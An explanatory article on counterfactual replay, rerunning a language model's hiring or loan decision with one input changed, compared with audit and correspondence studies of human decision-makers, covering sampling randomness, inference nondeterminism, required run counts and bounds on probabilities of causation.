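# Rerunning AI decisions with changed inputs: what it explains, and why it cannot be done with people

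## What it means to rerun a decision, and why people do not allow it

Counterfactual replay is a way to find out what influenced an AI model's decision. An investigator changes one thing in the recorded input, runs the same model again and compares the answers. The method suits language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a stored model can start again from the state it was in before it answered, and a person cannot.

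Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen job applications. Given the job advertisement, the employer's instructions and an application from a man named Jamal Jones, the model outputs "reject". Jones suspects that his name counted against him. If a recruiter had rejected him, he could ask for her reasons and decide whether to believe them. With the model, someone can change only the name, to Brendan Miller, and submit the file again. If the output is now "invite", the name looks like the cause. How far that inference holds depends on how a language model produces its output.

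The prompt is the text that goes into the model. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a score for every token that could come next. The scores depend on the prompt and on the model's weights, which are numbers it learned in training and which stay fixed while it is in use. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities, and a program uses these to pick one token at random. The program adds that token to the text, and the model repeats the calculation for the next one.

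A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-support model has four possible next steps: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, the model looks up the order with probability 0.637 and denies the request with probability 0.019. At temperature 2, those probabilities become 0.453 and 0.079, so a denial is about four times as likely even though the customer's message is the same. At temperature 0, by convention, the program takes the token with the highest score.

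Jones's refusal may therefore have been partly luck. Suppose the model rejects his file in 70 of 100 runs. If a single rerun under the name Miller ends in an invitation, that proves very little, since 30 of 100 runs under his own name also end in one. Unchanged reruns, in which the model runs again with nothing altered, show how much its answers vary by chance. The share of runs that end in a given decision is the decision rate, and the effect of a change is the difference between the rates with and without it. If the model rejects the Miller version in 60 of 100 runs, the effect of the name is 10 percentage points.

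Chance variation can be large. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models play Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles in which players argue and then vote someone out. They saved 30 games at the start of each game day and replayed the days with one player's messages reworded. In control replays without rewording, 14.2% of the other players' votes and 9.3% of the night-time moves still differed from the original game. Plainer wording raised the figure for votes by about 2 points, which was within the margin of error. Without the controls, a reader could have attributed all the changed votes, roughly one in six, to the wording. Small differences can grow over a whole day of conversation, so a one-word verdict on an application may well vary less.

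### The reset problem

To claim that the name mattered is to compare the outcome that occurred with the one that would have occurred under the other name. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, the statistician Paul Holland (1986) set out this comparison using a simplified version of a model he credited to a fellow statistician, Donald Rubin. For a unit *u*, which may be a person or a machine, Yt(u) is the outcome under a treatment *t* and Yc(u) is the outcome under an alternative *c*. The effect of the treatment on that unit is Yt(u) − Yc(u). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, which Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. A fourth grader who spends the year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the standard one, so nobody can observe the test score that the standard course would have produced.

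Some cases look easier, such as a light switch. Anyone who flicks one believes they know what the room would have been like if they had not. Holland traced this confidence to two assumptions: temporal stability, which means that the response does not depend on when the trial takes place, and causal transience, which means that the first trial does not affect the result of the second. Neither can be proved, but both are plausible for light switches.

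These assumptions do not hold for a recruiter. She remembers the file, so a second copy under a new name will seem familiar or make her suspect a trap. She also remembers her first answer and may want to be consistent with it or make up for it. By the afternoon she is tired and has forty other applications in mind. Waiting a year until she has forgotten the file would help with the memory problem, but by then she would have more experience and be hiring in a different market.

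With people, researchers can still use what Holland called the statistical solution, which is to assign the two names at random across many recruiters and compare the averages. This gives a sound estimate of the average effect across the group, but it doesn't show whether the name influenced a particular recruiter or caused a particular refusal.

A stored model is much more like the light switch. Answering a question does not alter its weights, and it has access to earlier exchanges only if the surrounding software puts their text back into the prompt. If the software leaves that text out, the first trial does not affect the second, so causal transience holds almost by construction. Temporal stability is less certain, because it depends on what the operator kept and on the machines that run the model.

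### What a faithful replay needs

Hydari and Iqbal sort the sources of variation by where they enter the system, and their typology doubles as a checklist for record-keeping.

| What the operator must keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version | The rerun uses different weights, perhaps under the same product name |
| The full prompt, with hidden instructions, earlier conversation and the list of available tools | The model answers a different question from the one it answered before |
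| The settings, such as temperature, and where possible the state of the random-number generator | The probabilities differ, or the draw does |
| The documents that a search step added to the prompt | The same search returns other documents today |
| The results of every tool call | Databases, web pages and clocks have moved on |
| The software that turns the model's text into an action | The same text leads to a different action |

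The last three rows matter most for agents, which are models that act in several steps, calling tools and using the results. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, built a replay system for an agent that answers questions by searching text passages. The system returns to a saved decision point, restores the state of the tools, and runs both the step the agent took and a feasible alternative. The same model finishes each branch. This changes the agent's action, whereas an audit would change its input, but both require a snapshot that reproduces the environment exactly, including details that are not shown to the agent, such as the tools' internal counters and the identity of the search index.

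Their search service ran locally and always returned the same results. Outside the laboratory, an investigator may have only a log of the tool results from the original run. If the name Miller leads the agent to search for something new, the log won't contain the result. The investigator then needs a working copy of the environment or has to stop the comparison at that step.

Even a complete record does not guarantee the same answer twice. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that one open model, given the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because traffic on the server varied. A server handles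 requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is enough to change the model's choice between two nearly tied tokens. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) cites earlier work that found the effect in final answers as well as in phrasing.

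The Thinking Machines researchers fixed this problem by making the order of addition independent of the batch, after which all 1,000 texts were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar fix in SGLang, a program for running models. SGLang also lets users set a seed, a starting number for the random draws, so that answers repeat even above temperature 0. These options are for people who run the model themselves. Customers of a hosted service usually cannot control how the provider batches requests, so their practical substitute is to rerun the unchanged input several times.

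### The argument of 2019

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2019) made the case for testing algorithms this way before the current generation of language models. American law forbids discrimination, but it is hard to prove because people who discriminate may lie about it, and some do not know they are doing it. The paper grants that algorithms are opaque too, since nobody can tell from the code alone what an algorithm will do, but someone with access to it can run it as often as they like. With access to a screening rule, it is "trivial" to ask whether a candidate would have been hired "if characteristic X had changed". For example, an employer's rule could be rerun on a high school dropout's record with a diploma added, to see whether the predicted performance rises enough to bring a job offer.

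They made this conditional on the law requiring firms to store every component of the algorithm, including the training data, and open it to examination. They warned that without such rules, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

Mullainathan had tried both kinds of investigation. In an earlier study, he and Marianne Bertrand sent employers fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names. His talk *Discrimination by Algorithm and People* (2019) gives Jamal Jones and Brendan Miller as examples and sums up the design as "All we've changed is the name." His *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019) likens the work to "a complex covert operation". The pair collected job advertisements every day, faxed résumés, set up telephone numbers with voicemail and waited months for a single data point. The bias they found on average did not show that any one firm was at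 fault. When he later examined an algorithm that allocates extra health care, the work amounted to asking it "what would you do with this patient?" hundreds of thousands of times.

The difference in labour is real, but it depends on researchers having access to the algorithm. In the talk, Mullainathan said researchers can very rarely study such an algorithm from the inside. The health-care study compared real patients' scores with their later health. It didn't change anyone's record, so it was not strictly a replay.

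A larger difference between the 2019 argument and Jones's case is the kind of program involved. Kleinberg and colleagues wrote about screening algorithms that take a list of features and return a score, and they explicitly excluded other kinds. Such an algorithm gives the same score for the same inputs, and each feature has its own field in the data. A language model samples its answer, so the answer to whether Jones would have been invited under another name is a probability. Its input is also free text, with no single field for the name. The name may appear again in an email address or a referee's letter, so a careless edit can make the file inconsistent.

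Changing only the tone of a message is much harder than changing only a name. Li and colleagues had a model rewrite game messages in four styles of politeness. Two researchers then checked 49 of the rewrites without knowing which style had been requested. Both judged the meaning intact in 63% of them, but in only 8% of those in the most indirect style. These figures are rough because one researcher was far stricter than the other, but they suggest that an investigator has to check each time whether only one thing changed.

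### One decision, or decisions of that kind

Jones wants to know what drove the decision in his case, while a regulator may care more about what drives such decisions on average. These can differ. Holland warned that where effects vary widely between units, the average may be irrelevant to the unit of interest, however carefully one estimates it. For example, a model might ignore names on strong and weak applications but use them in borderline ones. An average effect of 2 points over 1,000 applications could then consist of 20 points on each of 100 borderline applications and nothing on the other 900.

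Researchers can measure only the average effect of a name on human recruiters' decisions. With a model, they can run Jones's own file hundreds of times under each name. This shows how the model tends to treat his file, but the refusal he received was one random draw, and the rates of 70 and 60 in 100 don't show whether the name changed that outcome.

One proposal is to hold the randomness fixed as well. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a known method that adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The outcome probabilities are the same as in ordinary sampling, but the random numbers can be recorded. An investigator can then change the prompt, compute the new scores and add the same random numbers. The original token can change only if its probability has fallen relative to some alternative.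 *Gumbel Machine* (2026), a study of student writing, works backwards from an existing text to random numbers that would have produced it.

If the model's decision is a single token, then of every 70 refusals under Jones's name, 60 would still have been refusals under Miller's name with the same random numbers, and 10 would have become invitations. The name therefore made the difference in about one refusal in seven, and if the random numbers were recorded, one could tell whether Jones's refusal was one of these. This result depends on the Gumbel rule, because another sampling rule with the same probabilities could pair the outcomes under the two names differently. The method also requires the model's scores for every candidate token, which an employer who rents a hosted model may be unable to get.

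## What experiments on human decision-makers can show

Suppose a human recruiter had rejected Jamal Jones. Researchers could not show her his file again as if for the first time, but they have partial substitutes. They can send matched applications to many employers, give one expert a long series of invented cases, show an expert the same case twice, or ask people why they decided as they did.

### Matched applicants and matched résumés

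The first field tests used live applicants. In one well-known example, described in the textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice*, Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent 38 testers to about 150 car dealerships, in pairs that differed in race or gender. Both members of a pair bargained for the same model at the same dealership, usually within a few days. They followed a script, wore similar clothes and arrived in similar rented cars. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did.

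This comes close to sending one dealership the same customer twice, but two people always differ in more than race. Testers also know what the study is about. In one hiring audit, their training began with an introduction to employment discrimination, and testers who expect discrimination may unintentionally behave differently in an interview.

Applications on paper avoid both problems. The study that used the name Jamal Jones was Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). The researchers answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 résumés. They usually sent each employer four, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively African-American name and the other a distinctively white one. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45%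 of those with African-American names. The gap of 3.2 percentage points was as large as the gain from about eight more years of work experience.

Because names were assigned to résumés at random, they must have caused the gap, but they did not cause most of the refusals. Out of 1,000 résumés with African-American names, about 935 drew no call, compared with about 903 out of 1,000 with white names. If an African-American name never helped anyone, 32 of those 935 applicants, or about one in 29, lost a call because of their name. The share is higher if the name helped some applicants and hurt others. In either case, the data do not show which applicants lost a call because of their name.

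The results for individual advertisements are hard to interpret. For 83% of them, the employer called nobody. Employers favoured the white names for 111 advertisements and the African-American names for 46. The résumés sent to each employer also differed in more than the name, because identical ones would have revealed the test. A call to Emily and none to Lakisha could therefore reflect the name, the rest of the résumé or chance.

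### From the average to a single employer

Kline and Walters (2021), in *Reasonable Doubt*, worked out how much such callback patterns reveal about a single job. They treat each callback as a random draw, with one probability for white names and another for Black names, and define a job as discriminatory if its two probabilities differ. This definition suits a regulator better than a court, which usually has to explain one plaintiff's rejection.

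With two applications of each kind, luck can easily look like bias. An employer who calls back half of all applicants, whatever their names, will call both white applicants and neither Black one one time in 16. Kline and Walters therefore interpret each job's results in light of the results from all the others. If discrimination is rare in the whole sample, this pattern at one job is more likely to be luck. In one experiment they reanalysed, they found that at least 85% of the jobs with this pattern involved discrimination. That is strong evidence against an employer, but it depends on how other employers behaved.

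Sending more applications to each job would help. Kline and Walters estimate that 17% of employers in that experiment discriminated by race, and that ten applications per job would let a regulator detect 7–10% of the discriminating jobs while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2% of the others. Among 1,000 jobs, the regulator would catch 12 to 17 of the 170 discriminators and wrongly accuse at most one or two of the other 830. An investigator cannot keep adding applications, because, as Kline and Walters point out, hundreds of them would probably overwhelm an employer, whose callbacks would then no longer be independent of one another.

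A large firm advertises many jobs, so researchers can collect far more answers from it. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. They sampled up to 125 entry-level jobs per company, each in a different county, and aimed to send every job four pairs of applications, each pairing a distinctively Black name with a distinctively white one. Employers contacted 24% of applicants within 30 days, and a Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points.

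Individual firms differed widely from the average. The 20% of companies with the widest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. For gender, the average gap was close to zero because firms that favoured men offset those that favoured women.

Kline and colleagues could also identify individual companies. They concluded that 23 of them discriminated against Black applicants, using a procedure that keeps the expected share of false findings to 5%, or about one firm in 23. In Kline, Rose and Walters (2024), *A Discrimination Report Card*, they published the companies' names and graded 97 of them, while stressing that the estimates are not a legal assessment. Other researchers have since put the same résumé design to language models, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

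These findings are about companies and do not establish what any one recruiter did. Kline and colleagues spread the jobs across counties partly so that few would share a manager. At the 23 firms, the data show discrimination in at least 20% of the jobs. The true share may be much higher, but a rejected applicant cannot tell whether there was discrimination in the job she applied for.

### The Heckman and Siegelman objection

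In 1993 the economist James Heckman and Peter Siegelman, of the car study, argued that experiments can give misleading results even when the applicants are perfectly matched. Heckman restated the argument in *Detecting Discrimination* (1998). Suppose an employer invites anyone whose productivity seems likely to exceed a certain threshold. Some of that productivity is visible on the résumé and some is not. The employer applies the same threshold to two groups and believes, correctly, that they are equally productive on average. The only difference is that the invisible part varies more in one group.

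Suppose the invisible part follows a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1 in the first group and 1.5 in the second, the spreads Heckman used for illustration. If the researchers' résumés fall 1.5 points below the bar, only applicants with unusually good invisible qualities pass, which is about 7% of the first group and 16% of the second. If the résumés are 1.5 points above the bar, only applicants with unusually bad invisible qualities fail, so 93% of the first group pass but only 84% of the second. The same employer therefore seems to favour the second group when the résumés are weak and the first group when they are strong. Heckman concluded that audits can find discrimination where there is none and hide it where it exists.

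He also thought the measured effects were small. In three sets of in-person hiring audits, employers treated the Black and white testers alike in 75% to 87% of attempts, and in Denver the Black testers did slightly better. In most of these ties, however, neither tester got the job, so they are weak evidence of how the employer would choose between the two.

Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, found a way to estimate the difference in spread. In a group where the qualities missing from résumés vary more, a better résumé raises an applicant's chances less, because more depends on those qualities. Researchers who send both strong and weak résumés can therefore compare how sharply callbacks respond to résumé quality in each group, infer the relative spread, and remove its effect.

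Bertrand and Mullainathan had varied résumé quality for other reasons, so Neumark could use their data. Better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American ones. In his model, this weaker response comes from a spread that is 15% to 37% larger among Black applicants, although the difference was not statistically significant. Removing the effect of spread raised the estimated penalty for an African-American name from 3 percentage points to between 5.4 and 8.6, so on this analysis the original study had understated discrimination.

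The correction itself assumes that employers apply a bar, that the invisible part follows a bell curve, and that a given qualification counts for as much on a Black applicant's résumé as on a white applicant's. The third assumption is the most doubtful. Employers may have responded less to better résumés from Black applicants because they discounted those applicants' qualifications, which would itself be discrimination. Neumark tested whether the pattern across many qualifications fitted this assumption and could not reject it, but he acknowledged that such a test is not decisive.

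The correction also did not confirm every earlier finding. Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied it to the ten experiments with suitable data. The evidence of discrimination in housing held up. In the labour market, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some of the lost significance may come from the method, which is much less precise than the simple comparison. In Neumark's reanalysis of the Boston and Chicago data, it made the standard error of the estimated penalty about six times as large.

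The names were assigned at random, so none of this changes the finding that they affected callbacks. The dispute is over whether the effect means that employers value Black applicants less, and whether it would also appear among real applicants, whose qualifications vary far more than those on the researchers' résumés.

### Many invented cases for one expert

A researcher can study one person's decisions by asking them to judge many short case descriptions, called vignettes, whose features vary independently. In judgment analysis, the researcher then fits a formula to the person's answers, with a weight for each feature. Because the features vary independently, each weight shows how much that feature affected the answers.

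Paul Hoffman, Paul Slovic and Leonard Rorer used this approach in a 1968 study of nine radiologists. Each radiologist judged how likely 96 hypothetical stomach ulcers were to be malignant, based on combinations of seven signs that an X-ray can show. The researchers wanted to know whether the meaning a radiologist gave to one sign depended on the others, and it mostly did not. According to a review by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published the same year, a formula that only added up the weighted signs could predict roughly 90% of the consistent variation in a radiologist's judgments.

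Jones's recruiter could likewise read 100 invented applications with the names assigned at random. The fitted formula would include her own weight for a Black name, which no correspondence experiment can measure. But she would know that someone was studying her, and if she guessed why, she could correct for a bias that she normally acts on. Her answers also wouldn't affect whether anyone got or lost a job. The weight would be an average over many files, and it might not hold for Jones's.

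### The same case twice

Hoffman and his colleagues had also slipped a duplicate of every ulcer into the pile, which is the human counterpart of rerunning an AI decision with unchanged inputs. All nine radiologists contradicted themselves on some of the pairs.

Memory is again the difficulty, since an expert who repeats a remembered answer looks more reliable than she is. Some material, such as fingerprints, is easier to forget than a job application. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Bradford Ulery and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners after about seven months on 25 pairs of prints that each had already compared. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints came from the same person and 90.1% of their decisions ruling out a match. Most of the changed answers became "inconclusive" rather than the opposite conclusion.

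About one decision in ten changed, although the evidence had not. Two answers per case are too few to show how the inconsistency is spread across cases. If each decision is a choice between two options, about the same overall figure would result if a fifth of the cases had a 50% chance of going either way and the rest were certain, or if every case had about a 5% chance of going the other way each time. The difference matters a great deal to someone whose conviction depends on one of those comparisons. With a stored model, an investigator could measure how consistent the decision is in that one case by running it a few hundred times.

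Real courts do not hear the same case twice, but outside events sometimes affect judges without much changing the mix of cases. *Testing discrimination in practice* cites a study of juvenile courts in Louisiana by Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan. In the week after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost a game, judges imposed sentences 7% longer on average, and the whole effect came from judges who had studied at the university. Because this is an average, it does not show whether the loss changed any particular sentence. A better-known study found that favourable parole rulings fell from about 65% early in a session to almost none just before the judges' meal break. The chapter uses that study as a warning about confounding, since the cases heard late in a session may differ from those heard early.

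### Asking people for their reasons

The usual way to find out why a recruiter rejected Jones is to ask the recruiter. The classic case against relying on the answer is *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of its studies, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. No shoppers mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually all of them denied that it could have mattered when the researchers asked about it directly. Kleinberg and colleagues cite the paper to support their view that defendants and witnesses in discrimination cases may be unable to explain their choices accurately.

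Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that the test was unfair because each shopper saw only one arrangement, while the effect of position appears only when many people's choices are compared. Their reply has some force. Without any position effect, each pair would have attracted about 25% of the choices. On the simplest reading, 25 of every 40 people who took the right-hand pair would have taken it wherever it lay, and they were correct to deny that position had influenced them. The other 15 were wrong, but nobody can tell which people belong to which group. The study therefore shows that people can miss a real influence on their choices, but it does not show how often an individual's explanation is false.

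Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individuals giving a false explanation. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three trials per person, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed at the time in only 13% of these trials, or no more than 26% when including those who later said they had suspected something. The rest typically explained a choice they had not made, and some pointed to features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

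However, the stakes were low, and the participants had no reason to expect a trick. The experiment also does not prove that people invent reasons for choices they did make, only that they will do so for choices they did not make. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment but had a trained interviewer help some participants recall in detail how they had chosen. These participants detected the switch in 80% of cases. Careful questioning may therefore recover more than a casual "why?", though noticing a switched photograph is easier than knowing why the original appealed.

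### How far a person can be rerun

Some experiments on human decision-makers are possible. The fingerprint examiners answered the same question twice, and a set of vignettes can show how much weight one expert gives to one feature. Kleinberg and colleagues wrote in 2019 that experimenting with a decision-maker's behaviour is impossible with humans, which is too strong if taken literally. The claim holds for the actual decision about Jones, because nobody can restore the recruiter's state of mind.

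Even if she had forgotten his file after a year and had not changed in the meantime, a disguised copy under the name Brendan Miller would give researchers only one more answer. If she were as variable as the model in the earlier example, rejecting Jones 70% of the time and Miller 60%, researchers would need hundreds of readings under each name to tell those rates apart, and she would recognise the file long before they finished. They therefore could not collect enough readings to separate the influence of the name from her ordinary inconsistency.

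## How repeated runs measure the influence of one factor

A stored model can supply as many readings of one file as an investigator is willing to pay for. Take a bank whose language model reads loan applications and answers "approve" or "refuse". It has turned down an applicant whose work history includes a gap of 14 months, and she suspects that the gap was the reason. Counterfactual replay tests her suspicion in six steps:

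1. Recover the record of the decision: the full prompt, the model version and the settings.
2. Run the model on the unchanged file many times and count the refusals.
3. Make a copy of the file that differs in one factor, here the gap.
4. Run the model on the copy equally often, alternating with runs of the original.
5. Subtract the refusal rate for the copy from the rate for the original to get the effect of the gap.
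6. Report the effect with an interval that shows how far chance could have moved it.

The third step takes the most judgment, because an investigator cannot remove a gap without changing something else. Extending the applicant's previous job by 14 months closes the gap but also gives her that much extra experience, which might win the loan by itself. Moving her whole earlier career forward keeps every job the same length but makes her start work later in life. *Transparency reports make AI decision-making accountable* (2016) describes a similar difficulty in a hiring system for a moving company, where gender and the ability to lift heavy weights go together. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University measure the influence of gender on one decision by holding lifting ability fixed and varying only gender.

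Alternating the two versions guards against changes on the provider's side. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which tests a planning system built on hosted models, lists unannounced model updates among the reasons identical requests get different answers. The researchers ran the compared methods on the same day, fixed the model version where the provider allowed it, and repeated the work on a model with public weights.

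### How many runs it takes

Suppose the model refuses the original file in 36 of 50 runs and the copy without the gap in 21 of 50. The refusal rates are 72% and 42%, so the effect of the gap is 30 percentage points. Another 50 runs of each version would give slightly different counts. The standard error, which measures this variation, depends on both rates and on the number of runs:

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 50 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 50) ≈ 0.094, or 9.4 points

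A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from roughly 11 to 49 points. If investigators repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true effect. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but the gap may have mattered a little or a great deal. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many runs.

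This formula fails when every run ends the same way. After 50 refusals in 50 runs, it gives a margin of error of zero, although a model that refuses 95% of the time would refuse all 50 about one time in 13. An alternative called the Wilson interval puts the refusal rate between 93% and 100%. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes replay software that uses Wilson intervals for single rates and a bootstrap for differences between rates. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the recorded outcomes and measures how much the difference varies among them.

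Small effects take far more runs to detect. The usual calculation allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and aims for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For two refusal rates *p* and *q*, the number of runs per version is then about 2.8² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)².

| Refusal rates | Effect | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 72% and 42% | 30 points | about 40 |
| 70% and 60% | 10 points | about 350 |
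| 51% and 49% | 2 points | about 9,800 |
| 4% and 2% | 2 points | about 1,100 |

Effects of 2 percentage points are worth looking for, since a Black name lowered an applicant's chance of contact by 2.1 points in the experiment on large American companies. An auditor who wants an average effect can spread the 19,600 runs over many applicants, but someone investigating a single refusal has to do them all on one file. Testing many factors also risks false positives, because about one in 20 factors with no influence will have a 95% interval that excludes zero.

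When the whole answer is a single token and the investigator can see the model's probabilities, no sampling is necessary, because the probabilities are the decision rates (Beckers, 2025, *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*). This does not work for a model that writes out its reasoning before its decision, since the final probabilities depend on the reasoning it happened to write in that run.

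### Why temperature zero is not a shortcut

Setting the temperature to zero would avoid this repetition, because the model then always takes the token with the highest score, but it would also change what the test measures. If the verdict is a single token, a model that would normally refuse the original file 72% of the time and the copy 42% of the time now always refuses the original and always approves the copy. The measured effect of the gap grows from 30 points to 100. If closing the gap had lowered the refusal rate only to 55%, the model would refuse both versions every time, and the measured effect would be zero. Neither result describes how the bank treats applicants if it runs the model at a higher temperature.

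Some models ignore the temperature setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study in which language models took a graduate economics exam, quotes DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model, which says that setting the temperature will not cause an error but "will also have no effect". The experimenter sent the model the same problem twice at temperature zero. Both runs produced the same correct answer, but the derivations differed, and one used about 13% more reasoning tokens.

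Even where the setting works, outputs can differ. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) ran the same programming requests 50 times at temperature zero and counted the distinct files. A model called RNJ-1, run locally, produced one or two. Claude Opus 4.5 produced between 3 and 10, depending on the request, and Mistral Medium between 42 and 50. Many such differences are harmless. Those from Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, were in variable names, spacing and comments.

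Thinking Machines Lab traced this kind of variation to the size of the batch in which a server handles a request. Variation can also arise when a server saves time by splitting a long prompt into pieces, guessing several tokens ahead and then checking them, or reusing calculations stored from an earlier request. *Vosti* (2026) therefore argues that repeatable arithmetic is not enough, because the rest of the serving software must also feed it the same inputs in the same form. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied the divergence caused by stored calculations, sending requests one at a time so that batches could not vary. It also cites an earlier study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. If an investigator reruns the bank's model on different software, some of the difference in its answers may therefore come from the software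 rather than the factor being tested.

Engineers have been reducing how much repeatable output slows a system down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab's original fix cut throughput, the amount of text a server produces per second, by about 61.5%. The reduction with SGLang's later version is little more than half as large. The slower arithmetic applies to a whole batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) reports a case in which a single request for repeatable output reduced the throughput of everything in its batch by 56%. The system it proposes generates all text at full speed, then checks only the requests that need repeatable output and redoes any part that fails. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads the calculations so that they always have the same shape, which raised throughput by 15% to 324% over the batch-independent method.

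These methods can make future decisions repeatable, but they cannot restore the conditions under which the bank's ordinary service refused a loan last month. Shah therefore treats the model's output as the only thing replay may fail to reproduce, and his software reports how often the replayed actions match the recorded ones. The 50 unchanged reruns in the loan example also capture this variation, provided server conditions were similar for both versions.

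### What the rates leave open about one refusal

The applicant received one refusal and wants to know whether the model would have approved her loan without the gap. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity, which in her case is the probability that the model would have approved the loan without the gap, given that the gap was present and the model refused.

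If the model read her file on 100 occasions, each occasion would have two possible outcomes, one with the gap and one without. There would be 72 refusals with the gap and 42 without it, but these totals do not determine which outcomes belong to the same occasion. The table shows three of the many pairings that fit these totals.

| Overlap between the refusals | Refusal either way | Refusal only with the gap | Refusal only without it | Approval either way | Share of the 72 refusals that needed the gap |
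|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 42 | 30 | 0 | 28 | 42% |
| What independent draws would give | 30 | 42 | 12 | 16 | 58% |
| As small as possible | 14 | 58 | 28 | 0 | 81% |

At least 30 of the 72 refusals must turn into approvals, because only 42 refusals remain without the gap. At most 58 can, because there are only 58 approvals without the gap. The probability of necessity therefore lies between (0.72 − 0.42)/0.72, or 42%, and 0.58/0.72, or 81%. Tian and Pearl proved that these bounds are the narrowest that can be derived from the two rates alone. A million runs would measure the rates almost exactly but would still leave a range of about 39 points. With only 50 runs per version, the ends of the range are also rough estimates.

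The width of the range could matter in court. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible only if exposure to a hazard more than doubled the risk of harm. When the risk more than doubles, the lower bound exceeds 50%, so the exposure was probably necessary for the harm. The gap raised the applicant's risk of refusal by a factor of only 1.7, so she would fail this test. Tian and Pearl call the practice conservative because the true probability can be higher than the lower bound, and in her case it could be as high as 81%.

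Narrowing the range requires more assumptions or more knowledge. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how to tighten such bounds when part of the causal structure is known. Under monotonicity, which here is the assumption that the gap never turns a refusal into an approval, the probability equals the lower bound of 42%. The estimate that about one in 29 rejected applicants with African-American names lost a call because of the name relies on the same assumption about employers. Epidemiologists make it when they assume that a toxin never protects anyone. When a language model reads one fixed file, the runs differ only in their random numbers and in small variations on the server, so whether monotonicity holds depends largely on how the software turns random numbers into tokens.

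### Replaying the random numbers

If the bank used the Gumbel method and stored its random numbers, an investigator can reuse them on the changed file. Oberst and Sontag first used this method for questions about what would have happened in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). They wanted to know whether patients would have fared differently if an algorithm had chosen their treatment, and tested the method on simulated cases of sepsis. They looked for a sampling rule with a property they called counterfactual stability, which means that a change can switch the result from one outcome to another only if the second has become more likely relative to the first. They proved that with just two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, so the method gives 42% in the loan example.

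For a one-token verdict, the rule works like drawing a number between 0 and 1 and refusing the loan if the number is below the refusal rate. The model refuses below 0.72 with the gap and below 0.42 without it. If the logged number is 0.31, the applicant would have been refused either way. If it is 0.60, the applicant would have been approved without the gap. If nobody kept the number, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes a way to infer random numbers that are consistent with the recorded output. Here, the inferred number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.72, so the chance that the gap made the difference is again 42%.

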